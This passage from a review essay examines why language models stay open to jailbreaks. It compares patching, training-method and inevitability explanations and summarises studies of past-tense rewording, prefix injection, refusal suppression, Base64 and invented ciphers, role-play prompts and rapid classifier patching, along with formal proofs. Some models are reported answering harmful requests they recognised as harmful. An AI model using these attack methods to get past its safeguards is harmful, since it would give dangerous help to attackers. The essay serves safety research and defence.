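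A good deal of research and at least one company's safety policy depend on this view, though few people hold it without reservations. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose patching jailbreaks quickly as an alternative to building a model that resists every attack from the start. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes a continuing training loop in which one model looks for new kinds of jailbreak and another learns to resist them. Anthropic's policy for its more dangerous models requires the company to find and fix jailbreaks promptly.

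### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) give the clearest example of a gap in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, so that a request for instructions became a question about how people used to do the thing. They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack on that request as successful if GPT-4 classified at least one answer as harmful.

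The attack success rate on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for reworded ones. With a single rewording, it was 57%. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B, the most resistant of the eight models in the main test. A second grader, Llama-3 70B, gave lower figures, including 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude, but the rewording still made a large difference.

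A comparison with an older attack fits the coverage argument well. Optimised suffixes developed against a different model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense questions worked more often on GPT-4o (65%) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (47%), as judged by the same grader. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that later models can be patched against known attacks and still be open to new ones.

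The researchers attribute the weakness mainly to a lack of past-tense examples in the refusal data. Earlier studies had found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages, and the researchers suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but differently in different tenses. They did not examine the models' internal representations to check this. They also suggest that models treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about the future. Consistent with this, future-tense rewordings worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude. Treating historical questions as more innocent isn't simply an oversight, because most people who ask them have innocent reasons.

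The researchers then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal. They tested it on the other 50. To stop the model from refusing everything, they mixed ordinary conversations into the training data. Every version of the data had the same number of refusals, so a higher share of refusals meant fewer ordinary conversations. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about subjects similar to those of the harmful ones.

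| Share of refusals in the added data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added data | None | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples therefore closed most of a gap that the original training had left. The 2% mix is the most attractive result in the table, since it removed two-thirds of the successes and raised over-refusal by only three percentage points. Removing the rest increased over-refusal further. At 5%, the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off. The zeros in the table are also uncertain, because no successes on 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

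The researchers tested the patched versions on new requests, but reworded them into the past tense with the same model that had produced the training questions. They reported results for these versions only on direct and past-tense requests. The experiment therefore shows that the patch carried over to new subjects, but not whether it would have stopped future-tense questions or any other rewording.

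Later results were less encouraging. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, the researchers repeated the attack and found success rates of 78% and 84% with the GPT-4 grader, or 50% for both with the other grader. The answers were often less specific than those from earlier models. In successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning typically acknowledged that the request might be harmful, but the model answered because the question was historical. This is a problem for the simplest version of the coverage argument, because the model recognised the danger and still made the wrong decision. Training examples could still correct that decision, but they would have to teach the model when history is a good reason to answer. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found that past-tense wording also gets image generators to produce forbidden pictures.

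### Rapid Response

Peng and colleagues tested how much a defender can learn from a very small number of attacks. They did not retrain the language model itself. Instead they placed a safety classifier in front of it, Llama Guard 2, and updated the classifier after each discovery. The procedure had four steps:

1. The defender observes one or more successful examples of a jailbreak.
2. A second language model summarises how the example works and writes imitations of it for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each kind of attack. The researchers call this "jailbreak proliferation".
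3. The defender fine-tunes the classifier on the original, the imitations and a set of harmless conversations.
4. The researchers attack the system again, with new examples of the same attack and with a variant that the defender has not seen.

The tests used six kinds of attack, including ciphers, gradual escalation and long runs of compliant examples, against GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. After being updated with one example of each attack, the classifier cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240 (about 99.6%), averaged over the models. It cut the success rate of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15 (93.6%).

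Fine-tuning the classifier was the best of five defences. Another defence had a language model write text-matching patterns to filter out the attacks. These patterns also did well against the original attacks, with a reduction of more than 15-fold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect against variants than the fine-tuned classifier did. This is roughly what one would expect, because a pattern matches particular strings of characters.

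The fine-tuned classifier blocked only slightly more harmless conversations than before. The researchers had adjusted its threshold to limit such blocks, and they trained it on harmless conversations from the same collection they used to measure over-refusal, which they acknowledge probably helped. A company whose users write differently might see more false alarms.

Some variants differed from the originals more than others. For ciphers, the classifier was trained on two codes and then tested on Morse code, which is a fair test of whether it had learned something about encoded requests in general. For the attack that fills a prompt with compliant examples, the variant only contained more of them. In every case the researchers chose the variants. Real attackers would adjust after seeing whether the patch worked, and Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knew how the defence worked might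 design attacks around it. *Rapid Poison* confirmed that concern in 2026 by showing that an attacker could corrupt the retraining process, so that the updated classifier blocked harmless requests or let jailbreaks through.

### Patching speed as a safeguard

If patches work, their speed can count towards the safety of a release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might argue this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in the paper concerns an imaginary company whose assistant, without safeguards, could help an amateur cause large-scale harm.

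The company lists "vulnerability patching" as a safeguard alongside refusal training, safety classifiers, identity checks and account bans. It collects jailbreaks from its output classifiers, from the internet and from people who report them for a reward. It also buys them on black markets if the price falls to what an amateur might pay. It adds them to the training data for the assistant and the classifiers, and updates these models every 24 hours.

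The safety case expresses the value of the safeguards as time. An amateur who needs r answers from the model spends

time = r/Q + E(r)

where Q is the number of requests the amateur would make per day with no safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get round them. The company estimates E(r) by paying skilled testers to attack the system. It then combines the result with expert estimates of how long people would persist, to work out how many would give up before succeeding.

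Daily patching should increase E(r), because a jailbreak that would otherwise have supplied every answer now works for a day at most. For example, suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use only three a day, the limit that the safety case assumes. Suppose also that a jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, which was the average for the four people who got all eight forbidden answers in a public challenge that Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes. Without patching, the attacker spends 50 hours. If every patch forces a new search, the attacker needs 20 jailbreaks and 1,000 hours. But if each patch blocks only the last wording, and finding another takes an hour, the total is 69 hours. Patching is equally fast in both cases, so nearly all of the benefit comes from how much each patch covers.

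An ordinary test would miss this effect because a tester who finds one jailbreak can use it on every question before the daily update. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the company patch after 24 hours or after a tester has obtained as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are too rare to test patching properly, the company creates several variations of each one and gives the variations to different testers.

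The safety case also allows for patches that fail. The company has a month to reduce the risk by improving its safeguards or, in the extreme, restricting access to the model. In a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, the risk took three months to cross the company's limit, so a month was soon enough. That result depends on made-up inputs, and the researchers call the model behind the simulation a toy. It also assumes that an amateur would need months of work to cause harm. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, they write, a month would be too long. They leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

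Anthropic used a similar argument when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy required "rapid remediation", meaning that the company had to show it would find and fix jailbreaks before they added meaningfully to the danger. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives a target of days to weeks and cites Peng and colleagues' experiment as an important reason to think this is feasible. Like Clymer and colleagues, the company assumes an attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months.

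### Whether a patch teaches the form or the rule

A model can learn to refuse a reported jailbreak by recognising its form, without learning what makes the request harmful. An attacker can then get around the patch by changing the form. If patches usually work this way, the 69-hour figure is more accurate than the 1,000-hour one.

Several results support this objection. R2D2, one of the models in the past-tense study, had been trained specifically against optimised suffixes, yet past-tense questions worked on 98% of requests, the highest rate of any model in the study. Safety classifiers have similar trouble. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a version of Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plain harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when the same requests were put into three forms it had not seen in training. Even regular retraining may not help with unfamiliar attacks, as *JailbreaksOverTime*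 (2025) found for one detector. The over-refusal in the past-tense experiment points to another shortcut, since a model that refuses 61% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects has probably learned to avoid the subjects.

Supporters of the coverage view can reply that these models were trained on too narrow a range of examples. A single example can't establish which feature matters, because the wording, length, subject and trick all appear together with the label "refuse". Each further example that keeps the label but changes some of the accidental features makes those features less useful as cues. Harmless examples that share the form also make the form a less useful cue for refusal. For past-tense questions, that would mean adding many innocent questions about history, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion drew their ordinary conversations from a general collection.

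Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. When the classifier was fine-tuned without any imitations, the original attacks and their variants had an average success rate of 12%. With the full set of imitations, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The researchers kept the amount of training data the same by repeating the observed jailbreaks when there were no imitations, so the improvement must have come from variety. The quality of the imitations mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write them cut the success rate by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily between the two.

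What the classifier learned from this variety is less clear. The imitations changed the harmful request but kept the method of attack, so the classifier could have done well by learning to recognise the six methods, loosely enough to catch close variants, without learning much about harm in general. To find out, researchers would have to train it on five methods and test it on the sixth. The main experiment gave the classifier at least one example of every method, so the 15-fold reduction is good evidence that training on varied examples can extend a patch for one jailbreak to close variants of it, but little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak.

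That may be enough for a developer relying on speed. If each patch covers a family of jailbreaks, the attacker has to find a new family every time, which is much harder than finding a new wording. But attackers can also automate their search. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that US and UK government testers built a system that refined a weak jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one.

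Anthropic does not expect examples to solve every case. It says that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that attacks revealing "fundamental vulnerabilities" may need new defences or changes to the architecture, which take weeks to months. After the government tests, it patched a weakness that let false notes in the text get past the classifiers. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in an encoding, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack.

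## The view that jailbreaks come from the training method

Anthropic allows for "fundamental vulnerabilities", which leaves room for a rival view that most jailbreaks come from how developers train models to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) set out the best-known version of this view in *Jailbroken*. They proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, then used each to design new attacks and tested them on the leading models of the day.

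### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that makes refusal conflict with the other two goals. In an attack that Wei and colleagues call prefix injection, the prompt asks the model to open its answer with a cheerful, harmless phrase. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. A refusal would then be a very unlikely continuation, so the model answers the harmful request. The attack works well on models whose refusals depend on the first few words of the answer, a weakness that later researchers named shallow alignment. Another attack, refusal suppression, sets style rules that forbid the usual words of a refusal, such as an apology.

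The same conflict appears in the formula for training by reward. Wei and colleagues cite the method behind InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. In simplified form, it looks for the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

where r is the reward for answer y to request x, π₀ is the model before this stage of training, and z is a passage of ordinary pretraining text. The β term penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and the γ term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. Both terms protect the model's general abilities, but they also work against refusal wherever refusal would be an unnatural continuation.

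Without the γ term, the best possible model satisfies

π(refusal) / π(compliance) = [ π₀(refusal) / π₀(compliance) ] × e^(Δr/β)

where Δr is the extra reward for refusing. Suppose that, for a plain request, the earlier model was 10 times as likely to comply as to refuse. Refusal becomes the likelier response once Δr exceeds 2.3β. If a jailbreak makes compliance 1,000 times as likely, Δr has to exceed 6.9β. The trade-off is therefore part of the objective, as Wei and colleagues claim. But a large enough reward for refusal can outweigh any particular prompt, provided that what the model learned from the reward carries over to that prompt. Competing objectives alone don't make jailbreaks unavoidable.

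### Mismatched generalisation

Safety training often fails to carry over to unusual kinds of text, because it covers far fewer kinds than pretraining does. Large models learn from the web to read Base64, a standard code for writing computer data as letters and digits, and can follow instructions written in it. Safety data probably contains few or no such requests, so the model answers as if it had never learned to refuse. Jailbreaks that use ciphers, split-up words, odd output formats or long lists of unrelated requests exploit the same mismatch.

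Like the coverage view, this view traces the immediate problem to a missing example. The two views differ on what happens once a developer adds the example. Supporters of the coverage view expect refusals to spread from the new examples to similar cases, while Wei and colleagues expect the model's abilities to keep extending to more cases than its refusals do, so that each repair leaves the mismatch in place. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself.

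Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness, which arises where safety training includes some harmful examples but too few for the model to withstand small changes in wording. They conclude that gaps in alignment are "structural, not accidental". But a supporter of the coverage view would propose adding more examples in those areas.

### The tests of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all long since superseded. They first tried 30 prompt formats, including controls and popular jailbreaks from a website, on each of 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' safety testing. They then tried the three most successful attacks on 317 new requests that GPT-4 and Claude had both refused. They labelled about 5,500 answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if the answer was on topic, whatever its quality.

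| Attack | GPT-4, 32 requests | Claude v1.3, 32 requests | GPT-4, 317 requests | Claude v1.3, 317 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | – | – |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | – | – |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | – | – |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% | – | – |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Best combination | 94% | 81% | 93% | 87% |
| At least one attack worked | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |

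The best combination used prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64, and restrictions on style and format. The last row includes 28 attacks for the smaller set of requests and only three for the larger set.

Claude's role-play results look like the result of a patch. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed, but Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format. At least one other attack still worked on every harmful request. Wei and colleagues conclude that targeted training is not enough. That was true of Claude v1.3, but a supporter of the coverage view would say that Anthropic had patched one family of attacks and had not yet patched the others.

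The controls give some support to the idea of competing objectives. On GPT-4, replacing the cheerful opening with a plain greeting cut successes from 7 to 2 out of 32, which could be chance. Reversing the style rules cut successes from 8 to none, which is more convincing. But Wei and colleagues could not see the models' training data or exact objectives, and they call their confirmation indirect.

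In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by training small models from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what the safety examples covered. They imitated mismatched generalisation by giving some tasks a second name that never appeared in the safety examples, and competing objectives by mixing safe and unsafe tasks in one input. Both produced successful jailbreaks. Two methods that explicitly trained against the unwanted answer made jailbreaks harder to find than simple imitation of refusals did, which is evidence that the method matters as well as the data.

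### New abilities and new gaps

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not fix either problem. A larger model trained on the same objective faces the same trade-off, and it has more abilities for safety training to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read Base64 and gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests, while GPT-4 did so for 34%. The researchers suggested that ROT13, which GPT-4 read unreliably, might become an effective attack once a later model could read it well. OpenAI's published transcript of o1 decoding a ROT13 request and refusing it shows that a model can sometimes refuse harmful requests in an encoding it has learned to read. Some attacks also worked less well on GPT-4, such as AIM, which succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4.

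The coverage view does not predict that new abilities will open new gaps, so later evidence on this point matters. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) used newly invented codes that the models had to learn from the prompt. With up to 20 attempts per request, they jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 86.3% of 320 requests. Eleven older encodings, tried once each, together worked on only 20.9%.

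Huang and colleagues' main results don't consistently support their conclusion that more capable models are more severely jailbroken. The success rate was 82.1% for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, and 78.1% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. It was also lower for GPT-4o than for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The experiment is stronger evidence that a new ability can create a vulnerability than that vulnerability increases steadily with ability.

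Other studies fit this narrower claim. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024), GPT-4o decoded up to 92% of requests in layered ciphers and complied with up to 78%, while smaller models usually failed at the decoding. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. This confirms the growth in decoding ability on more recent models, but it doesn't show that refusals failed to keep up. Skill at recognising harm can also be a weakness. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models with an attack that exploits a model's ability to tell which answers are harmful.

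The best evidence on the other side comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They attacked models of about 8 million to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) by adding strings of tokens to the input. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On a spam-filtering task, one model with more than 50 times the parameters of another was easier to fool. But when the researchers trained the models on examples of attacks, larger ones needed fewer examples and often resisted unfamiliar attacks better. Attackers still had the advantage at every size tested, though it shrank as models grew.

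These results are consistent with Wei and colleagues' claim that scale alone is not enough, but they do not rule out that scale combined with more training on attacks would be enough. They provide little evidence about ciphers, because Howe and colleagues tested only added strings, mostly on models that classified text.

### Old weaknesses in new forms

If the training method is at fault, a patched family of jailbreaks should also return in a new form. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example with prompts that break off where the natural continuation is harmful. After safety training on three kinds of these prompts, the model became more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. The researchers think it had learned surface patterns rather than the underlying idea. They also point to a conflict between abrupt refusal and the pretrained tendency to finish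 a text coherently, which is a case of competing objectives.

Attackers can also combine existing techniques. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) did this in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* and raised the attack success rate on an open OpenAI model from 14.3% to 71.4%. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques, so developers could not cover them all with training examples. They would need the model's refusals of individual techniques to carry over to combinations.

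*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports a single prompt that worked on leading models from several companies. A weakness shared by these models is unlikely to be one team's oversight. It could come from adding safety training after pretraining, which all the companies do, or from shared blind spots in their data. The researchers attribute poetic jailbreaks mainly to mismatched generalisation and narrative ones to competing objectives, but add that both causes probably operate in each. Because it is so easy to explain a jailbreak by these two causes after it has worked, the theory is more useful when researchers can use it to predict which attacks will succeed.

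Even if the training method always leaves gaps, it may leave fewer each year. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the eleven older encodings succeeded on 39.7% of requests to Claude 3 Haiku, 27.8% to Claude 3 Opus and 20.9% to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhu and colleagues write that safeguards, by which they mainly mean filters that block inputs and outputs, have become more robust and now push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks. Progress on known attacks is compatible with either view. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure whether an equally skilled search finds fewer new families of jailbreaks against each generation of models.

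### The argument from security's history

Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, draw a similar conclusion from the history of software. They compare safety fine-tuning to the cat-and-mouse games of computer security, in which defenders block each attack narrowly and leave similar ones open. Attackers have the easier task, because a jailbreak may take only a few words, while a defence takes research and retraining and often fails against other attacks. Developers also add safety to a model that already exists, just as engineers have had to add security to the internet's routing system, whose original design included no way to check whether a network's announcements were true.

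Williams-King and colleagues' main example is memory corruption, in which an attacker gets a program to overwrite memory it should not touch. Such errors account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. Decades of defences for programs in C and C++ have not ended them, whereas languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them by design. The researchers predict that attackers will keep winning against language models until developers adopt similarly principled defences, such as designs that come with proofs of safety or limits on the probability of harm.

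The history supports the prediction about narrow fixes better than the hope of a cure. A Rust compiler can check memory use because the rule is exact, but there is no such rule for harm. A safety guarantee would need to cover human intentions, which the researchers acknowledge are hard to formalise.

Some of their examples also have simpler explanations. They got GPT-4o to answer a question about breaking into a car by asking in Japanese for a reply in English, and they suggest that its safety data covered each language but not the mixture. Training on a batch of mixed examples might have fixed this. In another case, a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months. OpenAI then trained its models to rank instructions by their source, which is closer to a change of method than a patch. Later jailbreaks still exploited the confusion between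 instructions.

### The argument from misgeneralised goals

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a stronger claim about what models learn. In inner misalignment, a model behaves well in training because it has acquired some other goal that happens to produce the same behaviour there. The argument runs as follows:

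1. Some requests are unmistakably harmful, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. No human grader rewarded an answer to them, so the training signal was right.
2. The model has read enough to know that people would object, and it apparently still knows this while jailbroken.
3. It answers anyway when the request arrives in Zulu, in the past tense or inside a data file.
4. It must therefore have learned narrow cues for refusal, and not the rule against helping people cause serious harm.

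The post presents this as evidence against "alignment by default", the idea that capable models will naturally absorb human values from their training text. If models absorbed any value easily, it should be the rule against helping with serious harm, because that rule is simple, common in the training text and heavily reinforced, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make it work.

One critic in the comments replies that a language model can play many characters, so a role-play jailbreak may switch from the well-behaved assistant to another character without changing the assistant's values. Andreoletti responds that what matters is the safety of the model as a whole, and that jailbreaks show developers haven't made the assistant dominant enough. This is a good answer about safety, but with it Andreoletti concedes part of the claim about the assistant's goals.

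The same critic argues that many jailbreaks deceive the model. A model that answers because it believes a false story is gullible rather than malicious, provided the story would justify answering if it were true. Such a story might even work because the model has absorbed some moral reasoning. Deception doesn't explain ciphers or gibberish suffixes, which offer no excuse for the request. But gibberish is also poor evidence about a model's values. *Eliciting bad contexts*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, includes the objection that enough optimisation of the input can make any language model produce almost any text, so some input may produce a bad output even from a model that is "not misbehaving".

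The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a jailbroken model recognises its answer as harmful. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, successful jailbreaks produced internal activity close to that of safe inputs. If large models work the same way, a model may fail to register the harm as it answers, even though it would recognise the harm if asked. That failure would be weak evidence about its goals. In the past-tense attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, the models' reasoning often did mention possible harm, but even those answers may reflect bad judgement rather than indifference. Jailbreaks are good evidence that refusal can depend on the form of a request, but much weaker evidence about what a model values.

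### What would count against the view

Mismatched generalisation implies that a model will refuse less often in a format that it understands but that its safety training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues' results for GPT-4 allow a rough check, if the responses they labelled "unclear" are those where the model didn't understand the request. Excluding those, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1 of 31 plain requests, 11 of 32 in Base64 and 5 of 12 in ROT13. The claim that abilities generalise further than refusals would be wrong if later models, trained by the same method, refused encoded requests as reliably as plain ones, even in codes absent from their safety data.

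The competing-objectives explanation would lose support if developers could strengthen refusal until unfamiliar prefix-injection attacks failed, without making the model less capable or more likely to refuse safe requests. Jain and colleagues achieved something like this on a small scale. They moved models' weights further in the direction that safety training had already moved them. The models trained by simple imitation became more resistant to jailbreaks and did as well as before on safe inputs. The same result in a large chat model would suggest that developers had used too little of the existing method, rather than the wrong method.

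The view would also be wrong if a substantially different training method left every family of jailbreaks as effective as before. The cause would then more likely be the kind of model than the way developers train it.

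## The view that every language model can be jailbroken and only the cost can change

Some researchers argue from mathematics, rather than from the repeated failure of training methods, that language models are inherently vulnerable to jailbreaks. They reason that if a model has learned harmful behaviour from its training text, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. On this view, developers can make jailbreaks longer, rarer or harder to produce, but can't eliminate them.

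Chen and colleagues hold a loose version of this view. They call jailbreaking a "structural hallucination" and argue that no checking procedure can remove every error from a model's output in a finite number of steps. The formal proofs are more useful because they state their assumptions, so researchers can compare them with real models.

### A model as a mixture

The best-known proof comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as a mixture of two components, a harmless one that is nearly always in charge and a harmful one with a small weight α:

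P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

Here P(s) is the probability that the model gives to a whole text s, and P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the harmful and harmless components. A prompt changes the balance. If the harmful component is more likely than the harmless one to have produced the prompt, the model leans towards the harmful component when it continues the text. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the harmful component after s = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

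Suppose the harmful weight is one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is typically 1.65 times as likely under the harmful component. Each sentence then multiplies the odds in favor of that component by about 1.65. After 28 sentences, the odds have grown by a factor of about 1.2 million and are roughly even. If more safety training then cuts the harmful weight a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker needs only about 14 more sentences.

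The theorem itself concerns average behaviour. Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and assume three things:

- The model is a mixture of the form above, with α greater than zero.
- However much text the harmful component has already produced, its next sentence supplies on average more than β nats of evidence. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty in the formula for training by reward.)
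- After any prompt at all, the harmful component's average score is no higher than some negative number γ.

They then prove that for any ε above zero there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) sentences

after which the whole model's average score for the next sentence is below γ + ε. In the example, with ε = 0.1, that comes to about 35 sentences. The proof is short:

1. Draw k sentences from the harmful component. The evidence adds up from one sentence to the next, so its average over all such texts is more than kβ.
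2. At least one text must reach the average. Take that text as the prompt.
3. The gap between the whole model's average score and the harmful component's is at most 2 × [(1 − α)/α] × [P₊(s)/P₋(s)]. For the chosen prompt, the last ratio is below e^(−kβ), so the gap shrinks exponentially as k grows and is below ε at the length given above.

The required length depends far more on β than on α. The table gives the number of sentences needed for even odds, rounded up.

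| Harmful weight α | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 139 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| One in a million | 277 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| One in a billion | 415 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| One in a trillion | 553 | 56 | 6 | 2 |

A developer could double the length by reducing the harmful weight from one in a million to one in a trillion, or by halving β, which means making harmful text less distinctive to the model.

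Some common defences also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, but a prompt that works still exists. If the developer starts every conversation with instructions to behave well, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates 100 answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker in the example needs about nine more sentences. In a conversation, each refusal joins the text and counts as evidence for the harmless component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh it.

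### How well the theorem fits real models

The assumption that the model is a mixture is easy to satisfy, because anyone can split a probability distribution in two, for example by the source of the training text. The stronger assumptions are that each added sentence of the prompt keeps providing evidence and that the harmful component stays harmful after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues can relax the first of these to let the evidence per sentence decline slowly, but the prompt then has to be longer.

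Nobody knows how to extract a harmful component from a real model, so the researchers substituted a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had fine-tuned to display an unwanted trait, such as a lack of agreeableness. The copy's text supplied about 20 nats of evidence per sentence. When they fed that text to the original model, its output approached the copy's. The fitted curve put the turning point at about three sentences, and the original model's behaviour changed at around that length. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

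Across the behaviours tested, the researchers estimate ln(1/α) at 18 to 30, which corresponds to a harmful weight between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. A few sentences were still enough to jailbreak the model because β was high, between 5 and 20. Safety training may be partly responsible for the high β, since it was about five times as high in the chat model as in the pretrained model for the same traits. If β rises fivefold, training would have to reduce a harmful weight of one in a hundred to one in ten billion just to keep the jailbreak the same length. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training generally raises β, but they don't establish it.

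The experiment is good evidence that a few sentences could change the tone of a 2023 model, but weaker evidence about dangerous requests. It tested disagreeable remarks and anti-immigration opinions, which require no special knowledge. The theorem covers only the next sentence, while useful instructions for a weapon would take pages. The framework can treat a paragraph or a page as the unit instead, but α and β would then have different values that nobody has measured. The researchers also needed the model's weights to make the copy. An attacker who can fine-tune a model to misbehave already has a harmful model and doesn't need a jailbreak, although text prepared on an open model might also work on a closed one.

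The harmless component can also produce conversations in which a user asks for something terrible and the assistant declines. If safety training has made such conversations common, a terrible request is no longer evidence for the harmful component. Only the assistant's compliance is, and a user of a commercial service can only imitate that compliance inside their own message, as attacks with many sample exchanges do. A model that had learned to refuse even after those imitations would have a low β for the text that users can write. The theorem gives no guarantee when β is zero, and Wolf and colleagues do not prove that training can't bring it close to zero.

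### When harmful answers survive training

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion through a statistical argument in *Mission Impossible*. They divide the prompt, rather than the model, into a concept (what the user is asking about, such as building a bomb) and a query (how the user asks). The attacker can change only the query. In this framework, the concept determines which answers are possible, and the query only affects how likely each one is.

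Su and colleagues first prove that a model that has learned its training text well will also reproduce the harmful parts. The guarantee weakens as harmful material becomes rarer. If 1% of the training prompts are harmful, the upper limit on the model's error for those prompts is 100 times the limit for all prompts.

They then consider a model after safety training and assume that harmful answers have become unlikely but not impossible. They also assume that the attacker can move the model's output probabilities a distance δ towards harmful answers by rewording the query. A jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold p, at which point the attacker needs about 1/p attempts to get one. The chance that the attacker can find such a jailbreak is at least

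1 − G × [1 − Φ(a + δ√(n − 1))]

where n is the number of possible answers, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a increases with the number of possible answers that are harmful. G describes how densely safety training packs models into the region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with picking output probabilities at random.

The result depends heavily on G. Suppose the expression inside Φ equals 2, so that the square bracket is about 2.3%. With G = 1, as for a model picked at random, the attacker succeeds at least 97.7% of the time. With G = 44, the lower limit falls to zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Safety training is meant to make G large. Su and colleagues say the result holds unless training has concentrated models in an "extremely safe area", but they still name the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable". That name is too strong without an estimate of G for a real model.

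They expect the safe region to be small because a bomb recipe can take countless forms, while people can write only a limited number of safe answers for training. But the number of possible harmful answers doesn't determine how likely the model is to give one. A model can have a million possible harmful answers and still assign nearly all the probability to a few refusals.

The assumption that harmful answers survive safety training has better support. Su and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got a variety of harmful answers to plain requests just by changing how the model picks its next token. Nguyen and colleagues' test of Llama 2, in which plain requests sometimes succeeded after 100 attempts, is also consistent with the assumption. But an answer that survives with a probability of one in a trillion is useless to an attacker who can't make it more likely. Much therefore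 depends on δ, which the theory takes as given.

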